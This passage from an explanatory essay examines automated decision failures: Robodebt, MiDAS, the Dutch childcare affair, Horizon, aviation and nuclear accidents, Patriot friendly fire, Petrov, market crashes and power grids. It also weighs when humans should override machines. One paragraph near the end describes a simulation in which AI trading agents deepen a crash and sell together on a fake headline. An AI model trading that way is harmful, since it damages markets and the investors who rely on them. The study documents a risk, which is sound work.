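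Compensation has taken longer than the scheme itself lasted. In a first settlement in 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The claimants challenged that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence their lawyers had not seen. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individually assessed payments are due to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

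Most people will receive little. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people from whom the government had collected an averaged debt, and up to A$50,000 for proven personal injury. It also set aside A$71.25 million of the compensation for the company that financed the case. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which appears to include demands the government cancelled before anyone paid.

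Some of the evidence about individual responsibility remains private. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission heard 39 witnesses in private when it reinvestigated six people. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, criticises the closed hearings.

### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits and also accused claimants of fraud. Its MiDAS software, in use from October 2013, could average a worker's earnings over a three-month quarter and compare that average with what the worker had reported each week. Someone who worked in January and honestly claimed benefits in March could then appear to have hidden income.

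The software sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software could decide by itself that the worker had committed fraud. The worker then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015 and finished reviewing them two years later. The software alone had made about 40,000 fraud findings, and 85% were wrong. Staff had some part in about 22,600 others, of which 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed, but human involvement evidently did not make the process safe. The state repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million in a settlement.

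An error rate of 85% is easy to detect. If an official had picked 20 of the findings at random and called the workers and their employers, about 17 would have turned out to be false.

### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

In the Netherlands, the harshest part of the process was a rule that officials applied to childcare benefit. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If a parent who had received €10,000 could not document a few hundred euros of that contribution, the tax administration could demand the whole €10,000 back. Officials often treated parents' mistakes as fraud and refused to let those parents repay in affordable instalments.

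From 2013, officials used a risk model to help choose which families to examine. It scored applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The scores came without reasons, so an official reviewing a file knew only that the model had rated it high-risk.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the country's highest administrative court kept accepting the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

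The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however officials had picked them, so the affair is weaker evidence against automation than its reputation suggests. The model shifted more of the harm onto people without Dutch nationality.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters run local post offices in Britain as independent businesses. Their contracts made them responsible for losses, and from 1999 the Post Office calculated those losses with Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. In one fault, a screen froze while a branch was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

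Many subpostmasters paid such shortfalls from their savings, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records containing that evidence, so defendants had to cast doubt on a system they could not inspect.

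*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, reported the complaints in 2009. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely reliable. In 2024, more than 20 years after the earliest prosecutions, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress and that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the affair. It also found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce errors, yet the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon's data were accurate. By July 2025, the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress.

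### Why accurate formulas and these scandals can coexist

All four systems were unlike the formulas in Grove and colleagues' studies, where researchers define an outcome, wait to see whether it occurs and count the formula's errors. The table shows how each system went wrong.

| System | Source of the error | Human role | Who had to disprove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | An unlawful rule that software applied correctly | Little or none before the demand | The benefit recipient |
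| MiDAS | A rule that treated mismatches as fraud | None in about 40,000 findings | The unemployed worker |
| Dutch childcare benefit | A harsh rule, and a discriminatory choice of whom to check | Officials reviewed files and demanded repayment | The parent |
| Horizon | Faults in accounting software | Staff investigated, and courts convicted | The subpostmaster |

Any of these arrangements could have used a risk score 10% more accurate than an expert and still been unsafe. Accurate predictions do not mean that the rule is lawful, the penalty is proportionate, or anyone will notice a mistake.

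Shifting the burden of proof also made the systems look more profitable than they were. The Australian department counted as savings the hours its investigators no longer spent contacting employers, but recipients then spent their own time searching for old payslips. Much of the time saved (S in the net-benefit sum) came from shifting work to the people the department accused, who were often less able to do it.

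Scale made the damage worse, because a mistaken rule in software repeats the same error across many cases. Human decisions failed in the same way in the Dutch affair, where officials and courts followed the same rule.

These scandals can't be used to estimate how often official software fails, because governments don't set up inquiries into systems that work. The comparative studies overrepresent formulas that work well, because researchers can compare experts with formulas only where someone records the true outcome, and agencies that check outcomes are more likely to catch a bad rule.

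### The right to contest an automated decision

One remedy is to give people a legal right to challenge automated decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it permits them, the person can usually give their own account, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A British law of 2025 allows such decisions more widely but keeps the right to contest them.

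The word "solely" excludes many decisions in which people also play a part. Dutch officials reviewed the files that the risk model selected, and people decided to prosecute subpostmasters. The EU's highest court narrowed this exclusion in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. That ruling depends on who makes the decision in practice, which also separates a decision handoff from formal approval.

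Even a real right of appeal may not correct a bad rule. Many people who challenged their Robodebt debts at a tribunal won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous rulings rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept sending the same demands to people who had not complained. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a public decision could have affected everyone else.

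The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, and that agencies explain these decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine their rules. Those measures would help people who suspect an error, but many who received Robodebt notices paid because they assumed the government's figures were right. Protecting them would require an agency that lost an appeal over its method to suspend collection and recheck every debt calculated the same way.

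## Accident investigations in cockpits, reactors and weapons

Aircraft and reactors record what their machines and operators did, often to the second. After an accident, investigators can therefore show exactly where a machine or a person went wrong, which took the victims of Robodebt and Horizon years to do. They can also identify the moments when a different action would have prevented the accident.

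Accident reports, like the inquiries into official software, are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Suppose pilots override a faulty device 1,000 times and crash 10 times. Investigators will write ten reports about the crashes and few or none about the 990 safe landings, so a reader could easily conclude that overriding the device is deadly.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The autopilot was flying and the captain had gone to rest. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot switched itself off, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at night in turbulence. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally prevents a stall.

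The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the remaining four and a half minutes. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague asked him several times to descend. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all the speed displays were correct again, but a stall warning was already sounding, and it continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot responded with full thrust and more nose-up, although pilots need to lower the nose to recover from a stall. When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

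The stall warning's design made the stall harder to recognise. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the measurements that triggered the alarm, and the alarm went silent. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the alarm came back, only to stop when he pulled up again. The computers had also detected that the speed readings did not match, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.

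Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or deal with the loss of speed readings at high altitude, so people with little practice had to handle an unusual problem, as Bainbridge had predicted. They probably needed to do very little, because even without its protections, the A330 stays roughly level if the pilot doesn't pull or push the stick. Gentle corrections to keep the wings level might have been enough until the speed readings returned.

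Earlier crews had also lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control. Many of them hadn't followed the official procedure, and some had dismissed stall warnings as false. Because their aircraft stayed close to their intended paths, the airline, Airbus and the regulators thought the procedure was dealing with the risk.

Air France had started replacing the probes five weeks before the crash and finished ten days after it. That summer it gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session, which included high-altitude flying without the usual protections. Training rules took much longer to change. The BEA published its final report in July 2012, but European airlines did not have to train their pilots to recover from such upsets until 2016. Airbus also made the handover to pilots less likely on its A350, which entered service in 2015 and can keep the autopilot on by estimating airspeed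 another way.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

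On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. According to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

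The crew had an override, a pair of switches between the seats that cut power to the motor that moves the tail. On earlier 737s, a pilot could also interrupt an automatic nose-down movement by pulling back on the column, as most pilots would by instinct, but Boeing had disabled that for MCAS.

The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested using the two switches, and the crew landed safely. The Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019) found that this crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and that nobody fixed the problem. The next crew therefore took off with the same faulty sensor and without knowing what had saved the last flight. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. She describes Boeing as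 the catalyst, but says the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

In November 2018 Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded 737 MAX pilots about the switches that cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, which stops the automatic system MCAS from pushing the nose down. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

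In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. In a statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, act only once in response to a false reading, and never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding.

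### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the automatic system responded correctly and the operators stopped it. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, both automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators assumed the valve had closed.

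About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, the operators switched one pump off and cut most of the flow from the other. They saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure.

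The gauge was probably correct. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank, so a high level there no longer meant that the reactor was full. The operators should have realized from the falling pressure that water was escaping. They closed a backup valve only after 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then more than a third of the coolant had escaped. About half of the core eventually melted, although the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

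The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported seven months after the accident. Equipment failures had started it, but the commission found that the operators' mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the plant would have suffered little damage. The commission also found that their training had left them unprepared.

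Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made almost the same mistake in 1977, after a similar valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so no serious damage followed. The operators at Three Mile Island never received a warning based on that incident.

In April 1979, within weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of the same type to leave the emergency pumps on until the reactor met specified conditions, so operators could no longer turn them off based only on a first impression of the problem. Over the following years, plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms such as falling pressure without first working out the cause. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, later criticised airline procedures on similar grounds,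 because the crew of Air France 447 had to diagnose the failure before they could find the right instructions.

### Überlingen

Airliners have a collision alarm system called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of its instruction.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The times in the table come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

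| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
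| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

The controller's colleague was resting that night, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, so the controller was covering two workstations and guiding a third aircraft to land on another frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert on his radar without his knowledge, and his main telephone lines were out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call him but couldn't get through.

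The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

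Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In May 2004 it was still asking the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for uniform and unambiguous rules. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a pilot training site, notes that ICAO has since accepted that TCAS comes first. European regulators required newer TCAS software, which is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't follow them, but operators of older airliners had until December 2015 to install it.

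### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003 the United States and its allies used Patriot missile batteries to defend their forces against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft. One battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Patriots later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after classifying it as a ballistic missile.

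The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had to approve the launch but had only about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Their information came mainly from the system they were supposed to check. The Tornado had failed to answer an automatic radio challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed their rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. A British inquiry also criticised the Patriot system because its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were far broader than the threat from Iraq required.

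In the F/A-18 case, the operators may not have meant to fire. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that they received an order to ready their launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and that the system fired as soon as the launchers were available.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust its software. This way of operating would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days there were nine missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. If the system detected every missile but mistook one allied flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false. With the same error rates, in a heavy attack with 200 missiles and 1,000 allied flights, it would raise 200 true alarms and one false one.

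In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said he saw no reason for Patriots to shoot at aircraft at all, because the allies controlled the sky and almost any aircraft in it was friendly.

The Defense Science Board published its summary almost two years after the shootdowns. It recommended more control for operators, better links between batteries and other air-defence systems, and repairs to the identification system, which had already performed badly in many training exercises. The board expected a new system, MEADS, to provide better links by about 2015, but in 2011 the United States decided not to buy MEADS. The American armed forces did not finish replacing the old identification system until around 2020.

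### Petrov and the false missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Soviet investigators traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

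Historians disagree about how close the false alarm came to starting a nuclear war, which popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on. Only the country's leaders could decide to retaliate. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that they would have waited for ground radar to confirm an attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Soviet command systems, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide might well have retaliated. Soviet-American relations were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

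Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Petrov and his former commander, who described it in the 1990s, and no public inquiry report exists to check their accounts. The incident shows that a person can recognise a false warning even when a machine rates it as reliable. It is much weaker evidence that Petrov's decision alone prevented a nuclear war.

Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm. Soviet engineers later reduced the risk of the same error by checking warnings against those from a satellite in a different orbit.

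### Who should have the last word

Many people conclude from such cases that a person should always be able to overrule the machine. The table sorts the cases by what went wrong, or nearly did, and shows what that rule would have meant in each.

| What went wrong | Case | Effect of giving a person the last word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine was wrong and hard to stop | 737 MAX | Helpful, if pilots know about the system and can stop it easily |
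| The machine was wrong and people had little time or information to check it | Patriot | Helpful only with more time or independent information |
| The machine was wrong and a person disbelieved it | Petrov | Helpful |
| The machine was right and people overrode it | Three Mile Island | Harmful |
| Control passed at the worst moment | Air France 447 | Harmful without better training and displays |
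| Two authorities gave opposite orders | Überlingen | Harmful, and the rule doesn't say which person decides |

The Überlingen collision is the hardest case for the rule. The controller, the Tupolev's instructor and the Boeing's captain each had some claim to final authority, but none knew everything the others were doing. The two aircraft's TCAS units were coordinating their instructions, but a person on one aircraft could overrule its unit without the other crew knowing.

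A power to override is worth having if

w·s·A > (1 − w)·m·B

Here w is the chance that the machine is wrong when it acts. The person stops a wrong action with probability s, avoiding damage A, and stops a right action with probability m, causing damage B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that TCAS gives 10,000 instructions and 10 of them are wrong. If pilots recognise half of the wrong ones and disobey 2% of the right ones, they avoid 5 dangers and create about 200. With so few wrong instructions, pilots would have to be extremely good at recognising them for routine overrides to help. Pilots should still disobey an instruction that they can see would fly them into a mountain, which is why the BFU's recommendation included an exception.

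A country has good reason to keep people in charge of responding to nuclear warnings, even if they sometimes hesitate over a true one. Every warning of a large nuclear attack so far has been false, and acting on a false warning could destroy several countries. If a country waits for confirmation, a real attack might destroy some of its missiles on the ground, but its submarines could still retaliate.

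The Patriot cases show that the answer can change with the situation, even for the same machine. In the hypothetical calculation above, w falls from 82% to about 0.5% when the system faces a heavy missile attack. Commanders could give crews more authority when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly, and let the system act faster when many missiles are coming, but they would have to recognise quickly which situation they were in.

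Accident reports contain little information about s and m. Simulator trials and routine flight recordings can provide better estimates, especially if airlines study the flights on which nothing went wrong. The day before the Lion Air crash, another of the airline's crews encountered the same fault and survived by stopping MCAS. A full report from them might have saved the next flight.

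## Failures that spread through exchanges and power grids

A fault in one part of an exchange or power grid can affect millions of people within minutes, because each machine's action changes the prices or voltages that other machines respond to. When an airliner crashes, by contrast, other aircraft keep flying.

### Perrow's theory and its critics

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and thought the official commission had blamed the operators too much. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people design and run them. These systems have complex interactions, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They also have tight coupling, meaning one event triggers the next too fast for people to intervene. The table gives some of his examples.

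| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. He also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. People on the spot in a complex system need the freedom to work out what is happening, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for that, so everyone has to follow a plan made in advance. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, and that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

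Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These had few serious accidents even though their work was complicated and hurried. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing, and in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, which avoids the conflict Perrow described. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. A carrier is also less tightly coupled than a reactor, because a pilot who cannot land can usually fly round and try again.

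Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but Sagan still found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots rushed to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

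Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, partly because the military had often failed to learn from its close calls. I don't think that settles the dispute. Something stopped every one of these incidents, and a theory that predicts an accident sooner or later, but not how often, is compatible with almost any record. In the net-benefit sum, Perrow's claim means q, the yearly chance of a common failure, can never be zero, but delegation can still be worthwhile if q is small enough. His idea of tight coupling is more useful because it identifies the systems in which an override comes too late.

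### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a rule for limiting a fund's losses. The fund sold shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as prices fell, and bought them back as prices rose. In a simple version, the amount it keeps in shares is

m × (value of the fund − floor)

where the floor is the value below which the fund must not fall, and m is a fixed number.

Suppose insured funds are worth $100 billion in total, with a floor of $80 billion and m = 3, so they hold $60 billion in shares. Prices then fall by 10%. The funds lose $6 billion, which leaves them $14 billion above the floor, and the rule now allows them 3 × 14 = $42 billion in shares. They hold $54 billion, so they must sell $12 billion. If each billion sold pushes prices down by 0.5%, prices fall by another 6%, which forces the funds to sell $5 billion more. By the time the selling dies away, prices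 have fallen by almost 19% in total.

Each fall is k(m − 1)E times as large as the one before, where E is the value of the funds' shares in billions and k is the price drop for each billion sold. At the start of the example, this ratio is 0.005 × 2 × 60, or 0.6. If buyers are scarce and k is twice as large, the ratio is 1.2, and a first fall of 10% causes a second of 12%. Unlike a governor's correction, which reduces the error it responds to, these sales add to the fall that triggered them.

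On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady found that portfolio insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, roughly 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Other investors could guess that more of these sales were coming, and some sold first.

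It is less certain that portfolio insurance caused the crash. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that all of them had fallen in October 1987, most by more than the American one, although few had much portfolio insurance. When Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash, many said they had been reacting to the fall in prices itself. People can evidently create the same loop by panicking. Portfolio insurance probably made the American fall steeper, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

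### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, programs did much of the trading that people had done on the exchange floor in 1987. The flash crash that year began when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, two American financial regulators. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

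Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If volume rises about eightfold, as it did during the crash, the program sells about 7,200.

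The futures fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that sales of just 1,100 contracts then moved the price by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. At that point the exchange's computer automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

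Some shares kept falling after the futures had turned. The New York Stock Exchange had switched several of them to slower trading, but orders went to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. CME Group, the company that runs the futures exchange, noted that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% above or below the prices just before.

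*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined records of every trade in the futures contract. A 2014 version concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash but made it worse. The final version, published in 2017, makes the narrower claim that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. High-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the big sale.

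The fast traders also tended to take the last contracts on offer just before a price moved. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of purchases that accepted a seller's price, but 58% of those just before the price rose. They showed a similar pattern when prices fell. On a calm day this speeds up small price changes that soon reverse, but during a large sale it speeds up the fall. A program can contribute to a crash while working as it normally does, so the danger is hard to find by testing the program alone.

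### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, began with a careless installation. In July 2012, a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers, according to the regulator's order against the firm, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

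The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had counted the shares it bought and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without testing the function again. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

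Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because they were not meant as alarms. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop the orders. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

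The accident at Knight was avoidable. The regulator pointed out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented it, and an automatic stop at a fixed loss would have kept it small. But it is still a good example of tight coupling. The staff could have overridden the system by disconnecting it from the market, but they tried to diagnose the fault while the orders continued.

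### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker on an exchange automatically stops trading when prices move too far. The United States introduced market-wide ones in 1988, on the Brady task force's advice. Today trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Since 2013, limits on single shares have also blocked trades outside a moving price band and paused trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

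A pause in trading could break the loop that made portfolio insurance dangerous. The price drop for each billion sold, k, depends on how many buyers are present, and a pause gives more buyers time to arrive. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best-known evidence for this. Prices started to rise almost as soon as it ended, but they might have risen anyway, since shares had become very cheap.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide circuit breakers stopped American trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the breakers had worked as intended. It found no sign of what economists call the magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a halt. The S&P 500 still closed 12% down on 16 March, one of the four days. Halts can correct a fall in prices caused by a temporary shortage of buyers, but not one caused by bad news.

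China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, once within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities then suspended it. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had good reason to sell after the pause, before the market closed. Such cases suggest design matters a great deal, but they are too few to show which design is best. Breakers also operate only on extreme days, so researchers cannot use ordinary days for comparison.

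Circuit breakers designed for past crashes may miss new kinds. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a market in which hundreds of AI agents traded one share. With 400 agents that sold as prices fell, a crash like the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. A fake headline could also crash the market, because many agents sold everything at almost the same time. The circuit breaker that pauses trading in a single share did not trigger in any of 300 such runs. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the AI models prevented both problems. This was a simulation, so it is weak evidence of how often real markets would fail this way.

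### Relays and load shedding

Grids need automatic protection even more than exchanges do. A short circuit can destroy a transformer in seconds, so a protective relay monitors each line and disconnects it if it detects a fault, often within a tenth of a second. One common type divides the line's voltage by its current. The result might be 200 ohms on a healthy line and close to zero in a short circuit. Suppose the relay is set to disconnect the line below 80 ohms. If other lines fail and this one carries much more current at a lower voltage, the result can fall to 75 ohms without a short circuit. The relay disconnects the line anyway, and the line's current moves to the remaining lines.

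Another automatic device, load shedding, cuts off some customers to save the supply of the rest. Generators across a grid spin in step, in Europe at a speed that gives 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). If demand exceeds supply, the shortfall draws energy from the spinning machines and they slow down. The frequency falls each second by about

50 × (share of power missing) / 2H

where H is the number of seconds for which the machines' stored energy could supply the whole grid. If a grid with an H of 5 seconds loses 10% of its power, the frequency falls by half a hertz per second. It reaches 49 hertz, where European grids begin to cut off customers, in two seconds. No controller could telephone enough factories in that time.

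Load shedding worked well on 4 November 2006. A German operator switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it, other lines overloaded, and the European grid split into three parts. In the western part, automatic devices cut off about 15 million households. The rest kept their power, and operators reconnected nearly everyone within two hours.

### The North American blackout of 2003

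On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint American-Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m., with no sign of the failure on the operators' screens. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. The operators saw no alarms and believed the grid was working normally, even when neighbouring companies telephoned about problems.

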